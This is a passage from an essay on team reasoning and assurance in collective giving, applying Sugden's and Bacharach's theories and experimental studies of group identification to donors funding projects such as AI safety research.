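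Present contributors do gain something themselves, because a catastrophe might kill them. But on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, 100,000 donors who give $10,000 each would lower the risk of extinction over the coming century by 1 in 100,000. Each donor would pay $10,000 to reduce her own chance of dying by at most 1 in 100,000, which is in her self-interest only if she values her survival at $1 billion or more. If the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the figure falls to $20 million, which a very rich donor might accept. Most donors would still be worse off if everyone gave than if everyone kept their money.

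The donor's position is then more like B's in the Confidence Game, where returning gives A 2 and takes 2 from B. Sugden says that B may reasonably refuse, because there is no mutual benefit to take part in. The donors are not necessarily being cheated, and they may be happy to pay, but their reason for paying is not the one Sugden's theory describes.

A defender of mutual advantage can't include future people by treating the generations as a chain in which each protects the next, because the help runs only one way. Sugden's definition of mutual benefit doesn't require everyone to benefit from everyone else. In one variant of the snowdrift, A's digging helps A and B, B's helps B and C, and C's helps C and A, and the practice is mutually beneficial because the help comes round in a circle. But if today's people form one group and all later people the other, today's people gain nothing from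 what later people do, so the chain doesn't meet the definition.

One could also count humanity's survival among the donor's own interests. Sugden lets each player judge what her interests are, and many donors would feel that their lives had gone worse if everything they cared about ended. This works for someone whose hopes for her grandchildren or her life's work are part of her own good. But Sugden deliberately distinguishes a person's interests from her all-things-considered preferences. If every moral aim counts as an interest, the distinction disappears, and a sacrifice becomes "mutually beneficial" whenever people approve of it.

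Regan's theory fits donors better. In his cooperative utilitarianism, each person joins with whoever else is willing to cooperate, and they try together to produce the best consequences for everyone, perhaps including all sentient beings. The cooperators can be a small fraction of those they aim to help. The wording of Gold and Sugden's schema allows contributors to acknowledge such an objective as U, so they can keep the requirement of assurance and drop the requirement of mutual advantage.

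They would then need a different reason to require assurance. Sugden wants to protect members from sacrifices that nobody reciprocates, but a donor who gives for the sake of future people doesn't expect anything in return. She should worry instead about her gift being wasted. If the effects of gifts add up, hers does about as much good even when the other donors keep their money, so she has little reason to withhold it. If a project needs a minimum number of contributors, she does need some assurance, but only enough to make her gift a better use of the money than the alternatives.

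### When the group has thousands of members

Assurance about each member is realistic for two donors, and perhaps for Henry and his nine peers if they all meet, but it becomes much harder to get as the group grows. If a donor thinks each of 999 others is independently 99 per cent likely to endorse team reasoning and act on it, the chance that all of them will is about 1 in 23,000. To be 90 per cent confident that all 999 will, she would have to think each one more than 99.98 per cent likely to do so, a level of confidence few people have in their own relatives, let alone in strangers.

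She might try to satisfy the premise by considering the members one at a time. Suppose that each of 100,000 donors has a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing to contribute. About five will probably fail, and the chance that nobody does is less than 1 per cent. Yet it seems reasonable to believe of any particular donor that she will contribute, and Buffon would ignore the chance that she won't. A discounter who rounds each small chance down to zero would therefore feel sure of the whole group, much as each asteroid operator feels sure that her own shot won't matter.

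Sugden states the requirement less strictly in prose than in his schema. In his 2014 paper, he asks for assurance that "sufficient other members" will act on team reasoning, while the formal premise covers every player. He also mentions a road network with a million users, all of whom benefit from a shared rule about who gives way. In any real population of that size, somebody ignores the rule every day. Taken literally, the formal premise would mean that one careless driver stops all the careful drivers from reasoning as a team.

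One solution is to choose a smaller group. Sugden notes that two of the stranded drivers could treat the third as part of the circumstances and dig as a team of two, knowing that he will get a free ride. Similarly, 20 donors who know one another well could leave everyone else out of S. This keeps the full requirement of assurance, but a smaller group can do less. If each donor gives $10,000, the cautious figures for AI safety imply that the 20 have a joint chance of 1 in 500 million of preventing a catastrophe. A discounter who follows Condorcet would ignore the chance unless the group had about 69,000 members. She can be sure of the other 19 donors, but she is unlikely to be sure of everyone in a group that large.

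The other solution is to require assurance only that enough members will probably take part. If a project needs 800 of 1,000 members, and each is 85 per cent likely to contribute, independently, the chance of reaching 800 is above 99.99 per cent. A large group helps because individual failures average out, but the average rate of contribution still has to be high enough. If each member is only 78 per cent likely to contribute, the chance falls to about 7 per cent. A donor who thinks the two rates equally likely is therefore only slightly more confident of success than of failure, and a larger group wouldn't make her more confident if the project still needed 80 per cent of its members. She needs evidence about the population as a whole, such as how many people contributed to similar projects in the past.

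This weaker requirement preserves the idea behind the treaty. A contributor can commit herself in advance and wait until enough others have done so, and a few defectors can't stop the project. But she gives up the promise that everyone who benefits will do their share. If 850 people contribute and 150 don't, the contributors are in the position of the two drivers who dig while the third waits. If the project needs only 800, each contributor's part also becomes less clear, because the schema doesn't determine which 50 of them should go elsewhere.

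She also has to decide how likely "probably" has to be. The natural way is to compare what the group gains if enough people join with what it loses if they don't. But that means maximising the expected value of U, and Gold observes that Bacharach's team reasoners do this under uncertainty while Sugden's don't. It can also require someone to act with little assurance that the others will. If the reform is worth 100 and a career of charitable giving is worth 1, Henry should campaign as soon as he thinks there is more than a 1 in 100 chance that all nine of the others will.

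## What to do when only some members identify

Henry's figure of 1 in 100 is based on taking the other nine graduates' choices as given and counting only his own career as lost if the campaign fails. But suppose the others reason as he does, and eight of the ten decide that the chance is good enough while two take well-paid jobs. The campaign fails, and the group loses eight careers of charitable giving. In Bacharach's version of team reasoning, Henry has to count all eight, because he compares plans by what happens when everyone who might follow a plan does so.

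Bacharach developed this version of team reasoning for groups in which some members don't identify. Gold and Sugden distinguish the group that people may identify with, S, from the team, T, which consists of the members of S who do identify with it. Suppose S is 100 donors who could pay for a research centre, and 70 of them identify. T then has 70 members, but the objective U still measures what is good for all 100, so the 70 may not benefit themselves in ways that harm the other 30 more.

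Bacharach's theory rules out the seemingly simpler option of having the 70 identify only with one another, as Gold and Sugden explain in a note. He treats identification as one person's psychological response to a situation, which happens before there is any team. A donor can't begin by identifying with the people who have identified, because there are no such people until somebody identifies with the whole group.

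### Working with whoever else cooperates

The easier case is one in which the members of T know who they are and what everyone else will do. Bacharach calls the reasoning for this case restricted team reasoning:

1. I belong to T.
2. The members of T have common knowledge that each of them identifies with S.
3. They have common knowledge that each of them wants U to be as high as possible.
4. They have common knowledge that A, and no other plan for the members of T, makes U as high as possible, given what everyone outside T does.

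Conclusion: I should do my part of A.

Only the members of T need the common knowledge, and they treat everyone else's behaviour as part of the circumstances. Suppose the research centre needs gifts from 60 of the 100 donors, and 40 donors identify with the group and know one another. If they can see that 20 outsiders will give for their own reasons, the best plan is for all 40 to give. If only 15 outsiders will give, the total can't exceed 55, so the 40 should spend their money on something else, even though it would be best if all 100 gave.

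Gold and Sugden use this schema to express a principle from Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). The principle is that each person ought to cooperate "with whoever else is co-operating" to produce the best consequences, given how the non-cooperators behave. For Regan, S is everyone, T is the people who accept his theory, and U is the overall good.

The blog post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010) describes the problem Regan was trying to solve in his book. He wanted a moral theory to be "adaptable", meaning that the people who satisfy it, however many they are, do the best they can as a group given what everyone else does. He proved that no theory can be adaptable if it ranks only external options such as "push" and "not-push", which can be described without mentioning the agent's motive.

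The example of the two altruists who care about the average payoff shows how easily a theory can fail this test. The average is 8 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 6 if neither does. Suppose their theory is "do what is best given the other's choice". Both can satisfy it by defecting, which gives them 6 instead of 8. If their theory is "do what would be best if everyone did it", they cooperate and get 8, but someone who follows it while the other defects brings the average down from 6 to 5. Two people who follow Regan's principle, and recognise that they both do, get 8, while someone who knows she is the only follower defects and gets 6.

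The principle works here only because the followers can recognise one another. A donor to AI safety may know twenty people who think as she does and not know whether thousands of others do. Gold notes that Bacharach preferred a more general form of reasoning because people often don't know whether others identify, or what those who don't identify will do.

### A plan for whoever turns out to be on the team

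The more general form is circumspect team reasoning. It replaces the list of members with ω, the probability that any given member of S identifies and reasons as part of the team. Bacharach assumes that ω is the same for everyone and that one person's identifying makes another's neither more nor less likely. The reasoners then look for the best protocol. A protocol assigns an action to every member of S, but only those who turn out to be in T will follow it. The schema is:

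1. I belong to T.
2. The members of T have T-conditional common knowledge that each of them identifies with S.
3. They have T-conditional common knowledge that each of them wants U to be as high as possible.
4. They have T-conditional common knowledge that P, and no other protocol, makes U as high as possible, given what everyone outside T does.

Conclusion: I should do my part of P.

A fact is T-conditional common knowledge if every member of T knows it, knows that anyone else who is in T knows it, and so on. Members don't have to know who the others are. Gold and Sugden give the example of an underground political organisation divided into cells. Each member knows only a few of the others, but everyone swore the same oath on joining and was told that the whole organisation swears it, so each member knows what all the others have sworn. Donors who all joined a movement by signing the same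 public pledge would be in a similar position.

To apply the schema to the two altruists, let uC be the value to the team when both cooperate, uF the value when only one does, and uD the value when both defect. A player who doesn't identify defects, since that is her best reply as an individual in the original Prisoner's Dilemma. Under the protocol "both cooperate", there are then three possibilities. Both players identify, with probability ω², and the team gets uC. Exactly one identifies, with probability 2ω(1 − ω), and it gets uF. Neither identifies, with probability (1 − ω)², and it gets uD. The protocol is worth

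ω²uC + 2ω(1 − ω)uF + (1 − ω)²uD.

With values of 8, 5 and 6, this comes to 6 − 2ω + 4ω². The protocol "both defect" is worth 6 whoever identifies, so cooperation is the better plan if 4ω² is more than 2ω, that is, if ω is above 0.5. A protocol in which only Player 1 cooperates is worth 6 − ω, so it is never the best.

| Protocol | ω = 0.3 | ω = 0.5 | ω = 0.8 | ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 5.76 | 6 | 6.96 | 8 |
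| **Only Player 1 cooperates** | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5 |
| **Both defect** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The critical value depends on what the team gains from joint cooperation, uC − uD, and what it loses from a lone cooperator, uD − uF. Rearranged, Gold and Sugden's formula gives the critical value as twice the loss divided by the sum of the gain and twice the loss. Here the gain is 2 and the loss is 1, so the critical value is 2/4, or one half. If joint cooperation were worth 16 instead of 8, the gain would be 10, and the players should cooperate whenever ω is above one sixth.

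If a lone contribution is at least as good for the group as none, cooperation is best at every ω above zero. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, for example, each cooperator adds 1 to the average payoff. "Both cooperate" is then worth 1 + 2ω, which is more than the 1 from "both defect" even if only one person in a hundred identifies. Similarly, donors who maximise expected value don't need to know ω if their gifts add up.

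#### Why the team is more cautious than the altruist

As an individual altruist, Player 1 should cooperate if she thinks Player 2 is more than 25 per cent likely to cooperate, but as a member of the team she should do so only if ω is above 50 per cent. The tests differ because the individual treats Player 2's choice as fixed. If Player 2 is going to cooperate, Player 1 would lower the average from 8 to 5 by defecting. If the team changes its protocol from cooperating to defecting, both members defect and the average falls from 8 to 6.

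The same thing happens to Henry. If the graduates who don't identify give to charity, "all campaign" is worth 100ω¹⁰ + 10(1 − ω), while "all give" is worth 10. Campaigning is the better protocol only if ω is above 77 per cent, although Henry, reasoning on his own, would campaign if he thought each of the others 60 per cent likely to. If ω is 70 per cent, the best protocol is to give to charity. The graduates who identify will follow it, so Henry has no grounds to think that any of them will campaign, and his own reasoning doesn't conflict with the protocol.

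Gold and Sugden's formula includes the case in which neither player identifies, even though anyone who does the calculation has already identified. If Player 1 takes this into account, "both cooperate" is worth 8ω + 5(1 − ω) to her, which is more than 6 when ω is above one third. At an ω of 40 per cent she would therefore cooperate, although according to the formula she should defect. The formula gives the better policy. Among 100 such pairs, about 16 contain two members and gain 2 each by cooperating, a total of 32, while about 48 contain one member and lose 1 each, a total of 48. Player 1's own calculation misleads her because it counts each pair with two members twice, once for each person doing the calculation.

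#### Taking the neglected project

Circumspect reasoning can also change how members divide their work. Suppose the two donors each fund project A, worth 6, or project B, worth 4, and a second gift to the same project achieves nothing. Suppose also that a donor who doesn't identify simply funds A. The protocol "Donor 1 funds A and Donor 2 funds B" is worth 10 if Donor 2 identifies and 6 if she doesn't, or 6 + 4ω on average. The protocol "both fund B" is worth 4 if both identify, 10 if only one does, and 6 if neither does, or 6 + 8ω − 10ω² on average.

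If ω is below 40 per cent, "both fund B" is the best protocol. At 30 per cent, it is worth 7.5, while splitting the projects is worth 7.2. A team member who expects few others to coordinate should therefore take the project the others are likely to neglect. This protocol also removes the tie that arose when both donors were sure to identify, because each has the same instruction and neither needs to know which of them is Donor 1. Above 40 per cent, splitting the projects is better and the tie returns.

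### When sixty of a hundred must contribute

With more people, success can depend very sharply on ω. Return to the research centre that needs 60 of 100 donors, and suppose for now that donors outside the team give nothing. Each gift costs 1, the centre is worth 250 if it opens, and gifts are wasted if it doesn't. If every member of the team gives, the results are:

| ω | Chance that the centre opens | Average number of gifts | Average net value |
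|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 3% | 50 | −43 |
| **0.6** | 54% | 60 | 76 |
| **0.7** | 99% | 70 | 177 |

When ω rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the centre goes from almost certain failure to almost certain success. The protocol breaks even at an ω of about 0.56. Making the centre four times as valuable lowers this only to about 0.51, because so few groups with a lower ω would reach 60 gifts. A good estimate of ω is therefore much more useful to a donor deciding whether to take part than a better estimate of the centre's value.

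If ω is high, too many people give. When ω is 90 per cent, the centre is practically certain to open, but it receives 90 gifts on average and needs only 60. A protocol that asks 75 of the donors to give still succeeds 99.7 per cent of the time and costs 67.5 on average, which raises the net value from 160 to about 182. But the 75 can be chosen in a vast number of equally good ways, and the schema yields no conclusion when protocols tie.

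The donors could break the tie with something they can all see, such as alphabetical order. If they have no shared list, each team member can give with probability 0.8, for instance by drawing a card from a numbered pack. About 72 donors then give, and the centre still opens more than 99 per cent of the time. Either method requires the donors to agree on it beforehand or to all find it obvious.

Donors outside the team may also give, and in a project of this kind their gifts help the team. If ω is 0.5 and each outsider has a 30 per cent chance of giving for her own reasons, the overall rate of giving is 65 per cent. This raises the chance that the centre opens to about 87 per cent, from 3 per cent if no outsider gave. If the team's members kept their money, the outsiders' gifts would almost certainly be wasted, so the members have a strong reason to give.

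### The chance that a discounter may count

When the effects of gifts add up, a donor needs to know ω only if she ignores very small probabilities. Suppose each gift to AI safety has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is a cautious estimate. Then 100,000 donors together have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing one. If only the team gives, that chance is multiplied by ω.

For their combined chance to exceed Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768, about 69 per cent of the 100,000 people must give. If 70 per cent are in the team, the chance is about 1 in 143,000, so a donor who uses Condorcet's threshold takes it into account and gives. If only 68 per cent are in the team, the chance is about 1 in 147,000, and she treats it as zero. A difference of 2,000 people out of 100,000 changes her decision, which is odd, but any fixed threshold creates a cutoff like this.

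A higher risk makes the requirement much easier to meet. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, an ω of 1.4 per cent is enough. A discounter may therefore care more about which estimate of the risk to believe than about how many donors identify.

Kosonen leaves open how discounters should take other people's choices into account. On one interpretation of her principle, they choose a threshold low enough to avoid Each-We Dilemmas. On another, each of them reasons as if she faced everyone's choices herself, one after another. A donor who reasoned this way would treat 100,000 decisions as her own and use the full 1 in 100,000, even if she expected only a tenth of the others to give.

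Under circumspect team reasoning, a donor may use only the success probability of the team she can expect, however many people could have joined it. "We all give" is a protocol for the whole group, but people outside the team won't follow it, so its value depends on how many people are likely to be in the team. If ω is 10 per cent, the protocol has a 1 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and the donor has to compare that figure with her threshold.

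A team reasoner who discounts small chances would also overstate the team's chance of making a difference if she counted every donor or every dollar given. Suppose that 20,000 of the 100,000 are in the team, and another 60,000 give because each maximises expected value as an individual. The 80,000 gifts together have a 1 in 125,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which passes Condorcet's test. But the 60,000 will give whatever the team does, so the team's decision affects only 20,000 gifts. Their joint chance is 1 in 500,000, which fails the test. In the research centre example, outside gifts made the team's contributions more valuable. When gifts simply add up, outside gifts still do some good, but they don't raise the team's chance of making a difference.

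### How much depends on ω

All of these results assume that the team's members know ω. On the account Gold and Sugden report, a person who comes to see a situation as a problem "for us" also gains some sense of how likely others are to see it the same way. This is believable for Hi-Lo, where a player can imagine a stranger looking at the same four payoffs, but much less believable for donors who have read different things, live in different countries and disagree about the risk. Someone who finds it obvious that "we" should act may also overestimate how many others find it obvious. If she puts ω at 0.7 when it is 0.5, she expects the research centre to open, but it almost certainly won't.

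Members may also disagree about ω. If half of the team put it at 0.5 and the other half at 0.6, only the second half think the centre is worth trying for. It is then not T-conditional common knowledge that any particular protocol is best, so strictly nobody can draw a conclusion from the schema. Even a reliable survey could mislead members if it measured only identification, since not everyone who identifies reasons as part of the team. If 80 per cent identify but ω is only 60 per cent, donors who confused the two figures would be practically certain that the centre would open, when its chance is 54 per cent.

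#### When people identify together

The assumption that donors identify independently matters as much. Suppose instead that all 100 donors read the same article, and it leads either all of them to identify or none. If the article has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding, the centre has a 70 per cent chance of opening, compared with 99 per cent if the donors identify independently. If the article has a 50 per cent chance, so does the centre, compared with 3 per cent under independence. No gift is wasted in either case, because nobody gives unless everyone does.

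If the two altruists always identify together, there is no critical value. They both cooperate with probability ω and both defect otherwise, so "both cooperate" is worth 6 + 2ω and is always the better protocol. A partial correlation of 0.25 between the players lowers the critical value from one half to one third. A player who identifies then has some reason to think the other does too, which is a modest form of the assurance that Sugden requires.

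Other kinds of correlation are less helpful. A scandal may reduce the rate of identification among all donors at once, from 70 to 50 per cent, without the remaining members realising how many have left. They then keep giving to a centre that has a 3 per cent chance of opening. Such a fall would be extremely unlikely in a large group if each donor identified independently, so a donor who assumed independence would be far too confident.

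#### Contributing alone

Even with the right value of ω, a member can do her part and find that the others haven't done theirs, in which case Gold describes her as "suckered". If ω is 0.6, the two altruists should follow the protocol "both cooperate", but each member who cooperates has a 40 per cent chance of meeting a defector. Bacharach could accept this, because some players in the experiments he wanted to explain do cooperate with a defector. Sugden's team reasoners would refuse to cooperate at that risk.

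For an impartial donor, being taken advantage of matters less than wasted money, and the amount wasted depends partly on how a project handles failure. Suppose the research centre returns every gift if it receives fewer than 60. A contribution to a failed appeal then costs almost nothing, so the members of the team should give even if ω is low. In the two-person game, this is equivalent to raising uF from 5 to 6. "Both cooperate" is then worth 6 + 2ω², which exceeds 6 whenever ω is above zero. But a project can refund money more easily than time, and Henry can't get back the years he spends on a campaign that fails.

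## What experiments show about identification and assurance

A contributor who follows Bacharach needs an estimate of ω, and one who follows Sugden needs grounds for assurance. Psychologists and economists have looked for evidence on both, mostly by having strangers play short games for small sums. Hi-Lo seems the natural place to start, because team reasoning easily explains why people choose high. Gold cites an experiment by Bardsley and colleagues (2010) in which 54 of 56 people chose high.

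Nearly everyone already chooses high in the Hi-Lo game, so an experimenter can't find out whether people choose it more often when they identify with each other. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma leaves more room for an increase, since only 40 to 50 per cent cooperate. But Gold doubts that anyone can tell whether group members cooperate because they use team reasoning, like each other or have higher expectations that the others will cooperate.

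### Tests against rival explanations

*Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) compared team reasoning with individual reasoning in two experiments, one using lifelike stories and the other abstract games. In both, most players preferred the strategies that team reasoning recommends.

Sugden replied in *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory* that the stories couldn't separate team reasoning from ordinary concern for others. They were based on "decomposable" games, in which each player's choice adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. One example is the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, where cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1. Individual altruists cooperate in this game as readily as team reasoners, so an experimenter who sees a player cooperate can't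 tell which of the two the player is.

Sugden accepted that the abstract games favoured team reasoning over the hypothesis that people choose Nash equilibrium strategies. But he thought the most credible explanation was a mixture, with some people reasoning as a team and others reasoning as cognitive hierarchy theory describes. In this theory, the least sophisticated players choose at random or choose whatever stands out, and players at each higher level make the best reply to the level below. If the least sophisticated players in Hi-Lo choose at random, everyone at a higher level chooses high, so Hi-Lo can't distinguish this theory from team reasoning either.

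Experimenters have tried to make coordination harder so that the theories predict different choices. Bacharach and Guerra did this by drawing attention to the worse option. For example, an experimenter might name it "rose" and tell the players that most people in earlier experiments chose "rose". If many players then choose it, the experimenter can see whether group identification leads them back to the better option. Gold reports that their small pilot modestly supported team reasoning. Other experimenters added more options or made the players' payoffs unequal, with mixed results. Thom and colleagues note that even within one experiment, team reasoning alone can explain the choices in some games and cognitive hierarchy theory alone can explain those in others.

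### Picking the same card

Thom and colleagues measured identification as well as choices because team reasoning, unlike cognitive hierarchy theory, gives a reason why people who feel closer to their partners would choose differently.

In their game, two players each see the same six numbered cards, such as five 10s and one 9, and choose one. If they choose the same card, and not just the same number, both earn that number of points. Otherwise they earn nothing. The computer shuffles the cards separately for each player, so neither can use a card's position to tell one 10 from another. If both players pick a 10 at random, they match one time in five and earn 2 points each on average. If both choose the 9, they are certain to match and earn 9 points each.

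| Cards | Each picks a 10 | Each picks a 9 | Each picks the 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 9** | 2 | 9 | – |
| **10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 1** | 3.3 | 4.5 | 1 |
| **10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 1** | 2 | – | 1 |

A team reasoner who maximises the pair's expected points picks a 9 from each of the first two sets and a 10 from the last. Under the simplest cognitive hierarchy theory, where the lowest-level players choose at random, everyone above them always picks a 10. Someone who only looks for the odd one out picks the 1 whenever it is the only card of its kind, even when that is a bad choice for the pair.

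#### Strangers online

In the first experiment, 632 British and American students played ten rounds online. Thom and colleagues tried to make half of them think as "we". This half counted words such as "we" and "our" in a text, while the others counted words such as "they". The researchers matched the students in the "we" half with partners of the same nationality who preferred the same candidate in the 2016 US presidential election, and reminded them of what they had in common. Each of these pairs also shared a lottery, in which one roll of a die could treble both partners' winnings.

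None of this had a detectable effect on identification. On the seven-point scale of overlapping circles, the "we" group averaged 3.28 and the "they" group 3.12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence favoured no effect over an effect by about eight to one. The groups also made almost the same number of choices consistent with team reasoning, an average of 4.8 out of ten in the "we" group and 4.9 in the "they" group.

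Across both groups, however, people who felt closer to their partners made more of these choices. The correlation was 0.18, so closeness accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in scores. Perceived similarity explains some of this, since a person may expect a similar partner to choose as she does, but the correlation was still 0.13 after Thom and colleagues controlled for it. Participants in the "we" group also thought their partners were more similar to them than the other group did, but they coordinated no better.

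It is unclear why the attempt to create identification failed. Many of its techniques were forms of priming, and Thom and colleagues point out that other researchers have failed to replicate many priming results. Participants also rated their closeness only after all ten rounds, by which time any effect may have worn off.

#### Friends and strangers in the laboratory

For the second experiment, Thom and colleagues recruited 220 people and asked each to come with a friend. Some played with their friend and others with a stranger. This time closeness differed greatly, averaging 4.5 among friends and 2.2 among strangers. Yet friends made about 10 of 20 choices consistent with team reasoning and strangers made 9.6, a difference that could again be due to chance. Friends also didn't match cards more often or earn more money.

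Among the strangers, closeness again correlated with team reasoning, at 0.25. Among friends the correlation was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. Friends seem to have tried to predict each other instead. Those who thought their partner cared more about matching than about points were more likely to make the choices that team reasoning recommends. But these guesses were not positively related to what their partners reported caring about.

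Thom and colleagues also sorted participants by their whole pattern of choices. About 46 per cent of strangers but only 21 per cent of friends followed a team-reasoning pattern. Most friends usually picked the highest number. People in the team-reasoning cluster didn't feel significantly closer to their partners than the others did, so the link with closeness depends on how one analyses the choices, and it is clearer in some individual rounds. When the options were 10, 10, 10, 9, 9 and 1, people who picked a 9 rated their closeness at 4.0 on average, compared with 3.3 for those who picked a 10 and 2.9 for those who picked the 1.

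These results show a correlation between closeness and team reasoning among strangers, but not that one causes the other. Pairing people with friends doubled their closeness but barely changed their choices, which is evidence against the idea that every kind of closeness makes people reason as a team. Thom and colleagues conclude from the friends' results that team reasoning doesn't cause closeness either. That is less certain, because participants rated their closeness after the game. Spending twenty rounds asking "What should we pick?" may make strangers feel closer, even if it has little effect on old friends, whose closeness is already established.

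Cognitive hierarchy theory can perhaps explain the choices, if different people make different assumptions about what unsophisticated players do. It has no obvious explanation for their link with closeness. But closeness accounts for only 3 to 6 per cent of the variation, so a donor couldn't use it to predict whether a particular person will reason as part of a team.

### When the other player knows too

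Other experiments bear more directly on assurance because they vary what players know about each other's group membership. Most use minimal groups, in which the experimenter divides strangers by something trivial, such as which of two painters they prefer.

*Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game* (Imagawa et al., 2026) describes a 1997 experiment by Jin and Yamagishi in which participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma with someone from their own group. Sometimes both players knew that they shared a group, and sometimes only the participant did. Participants favoured their own group only when both players knew. Otherwise, they cooperated at about the same rate as with someone from the other group.

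*Group membership, team preferences, and expectations* (Guala, Mittone and Ploner, 2013) reports much the same result in a Prisoner's Dilemma with more than two possible actions. Belonging to the same group consistently increased cooperation only when the players had common knowledge of it. When just one of them knew, the effect was inconsistent. Guala and his colleagues tried three ways of creating group identity, and one failed, as the "we" treatment did for Thom and colleagues.

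Sugden and Bacharach can both explain why shared knowledge matters. If Player 1 knows that Player 2 is unaware of their shared group, she has little reason to think that Player 2 identifies with it. She then lacks assurance in Sugden's theory, and in Bacharach's she should use a low ω, which makes defecting the better protocol in many Prisoner's Dilemmas. But Imagawa and colleagues cite work by Kiyonari (2002) suggesting that people favour their own group only if they both expect its members to cooperate and have the goal of cooperating themselves.

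*Adaptive foundation of group-based reciprocity* reports a version in which all 89 participants moved second, after a first player who had cooperated fully. They still favoured their own group only if each player knew the other's membership. Uncertainty about the first player's choice can't explain this, because the participants knew what it was. Sugden's account of the Trust Game can explain it, because a first player who doesn't know that the two share a group can't have cooperated as a fellow member, so the second player has no such act to repay. The simpler rule of doing one's part whenever others do theirs would give the second player the same reason to cooperate whether or not the first player knew they shared a group.

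But shared knowledge also matters in a game where nobody needs assurance. Yamagishi and Mifune (2008), in *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?*, used the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other receives a share. The recipient makes no choice, so the giver needs no assurance about what the recipient will do. They compared a condition in which both players knew they shared a group with one in which only the giver knew. The results supported the theory that givers favour their own group only when the recipient also knows.

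Yamagishi and Mifune's explanation, the group heuristic, is that people tend to treat a group as a system in which a member who does a favour for one person gets one back from another, and a member who behaves badly loses her reputation. If the recipient doesn't know which group the giver belongs to, the giver's reputation in the group isn't at risk. The group heuristic also explains the Prisoner's Dilemma results without anyone reasoning as a team. It is a serious rival to the assurance explanation, and the dictator game results support it over assurance.

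People in real groups don't always behave like people in minimal groups. When researchers in Japan grouped participants by nationality, Japanese participants cooperated more with Australians or Koreans than with other Japanese people, and shared knowledge of nationality made no difference.

### Trusting a stranger from the same group

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an experimenter has to infer that group members now see cooperation as best for both of them. Imagawa and colleagues (November 2025) avoided the need for this inference by using a stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation is already best for each player. If both cooperate, each gets 200 yen. A player who doesn't cooperate gets 100 yen whatever the other does, and one who cooperates alone gets nothing. A player who cares only about her own payment should therefore cooperate if she thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to.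 The game is a small version of the research centre example, in which the centre opens only if everyone contributes.

The 287 people in the final sample believed they belonged to a group that preferred paintings by Klee. Each made one choice with a partner from the Klee group, one with a partner from a Kandinsky group, and one with a stranger whose group neither player knew. They also predicted what each partner would do.

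| Partner | Cooperated | Expected the partner to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Same group** | 78% | 81% |
| **Group unknown** | 71% | 71% |
| **Other group** | 66% | 67% |

People who expected more cooperation from their own group than from the other group were much more likely to cooperate more with their own. This held when Imagawa and colleagues controlled for how generously each person would divide money with members of each group, so simply caring more about one's own group doesn't explain it.

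The result supports Hindriks's view that people can trust one another because they share a category, without any record of how the others behave. It also shows that a trivial group label adds little, since 71 per cent cooperated with a stranger they knew nothing about. Imagawa and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions, because participants predicted their partner's choice only after making their own. Someone who has just decided to cooperate may say she expects her partner to cooperate too, in order to make her own decision look sensible. The lower rate of cooperation with the Kandinsky group surprised the researchers, who think it could be due to chance.

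Expectations also seem to matter in larger groups that have real ties. In *The Surprising Capacity of the Company You Keep*, Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2019) studied weak-link games, in which everyone's payoff depends on the member who contributes least. They measured each group's cohesion by adapting a scale of closeness between people. More cohesive groups were more likely to reach outcomes that were better for everyone, and the result held in a preregistered replication. The researchers identify members' beliefs about one another, rather than their concern for one another, as a primary reason.

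Cohesion helps in weak-link games, but friends did no better than strangers in the card game, probably because the games pose different problems. In a weak-link game, everyone can see that it would be best for all to contribute a lot, and a member only has to decide whether the others will. In the card game, friends could trust each other completely and still disagree about whether to look for the highest number or the odd one out.

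Shared knowledge can also discourage cooperation. In *Making good cider out of bad apples*, Nagatsu, Larsen and colleagues (2018) had pairs play a repeated public goods game, where each player chooses how much to contribute to a fund that benefits both. Each pair consisted of either two selfish players or two players who contribute if others do. Selfish players cooperated slightly less when told what sort of partner they had. But when players could signal how much they expected from each other, would-be free riders cooperated more. The signals didn't commit anyone to contribute, so they must have worked in some other way, perhaps by making it harder to let a partner down or by giving players reason to think their partner meant to contribute too.

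### From pairs of strangers to thousands of donors

Donors who share an impartial aim face a situation more like the stag hunt or the card game than an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, because none of them gains by her own standard when another donor's money is wasted. Coordination games are therefore the better guide to their behaviour, but their results are not a direct estimate of ω for donors. The 46 per cent of strangers who followed a team-reasoning pattern were mostly students choosing cards, and the 78 per cent who cooperated in the stag hunt may have done so because they expected to earn more.

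Cooperation in pairs is also a poor guide to larger projects. Even if each person cooperates 78 per cent of the time, ten people deciding independently would all cooperate only about 8 per cent of the time. Some projects can succeed without every contributor, but the experiments with pairs give little idea of how people behave when they know this.

Laboratory players also agree about what they are trying to achieve, because the experimenter shows them the payoffs. Two donors who both want humanity to survive may disagree about which risk is largest and whether a given project would reduce it. Unlike the strangers in these games, many people who work on the same problem know one another, or at least one another's record. If they behave like the friends in the card game, they will try to predict each other rather than ask what they should all do. Thom et al. make a similar point about workplaces,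 where most people deal with colleagues rather than strangers.

Dawes, van de Kragt and Orbell found in 1988 that people contributed considerably more to a public good when the benefits went to their own group than when they went to another group, even if the experimenter had created the groups arbitrarily. A donor might count all of humanity as her group, but feeling that she belongs to a movement or profession could make her more willing to help its members without making her more willing to help people who don't exist yet.

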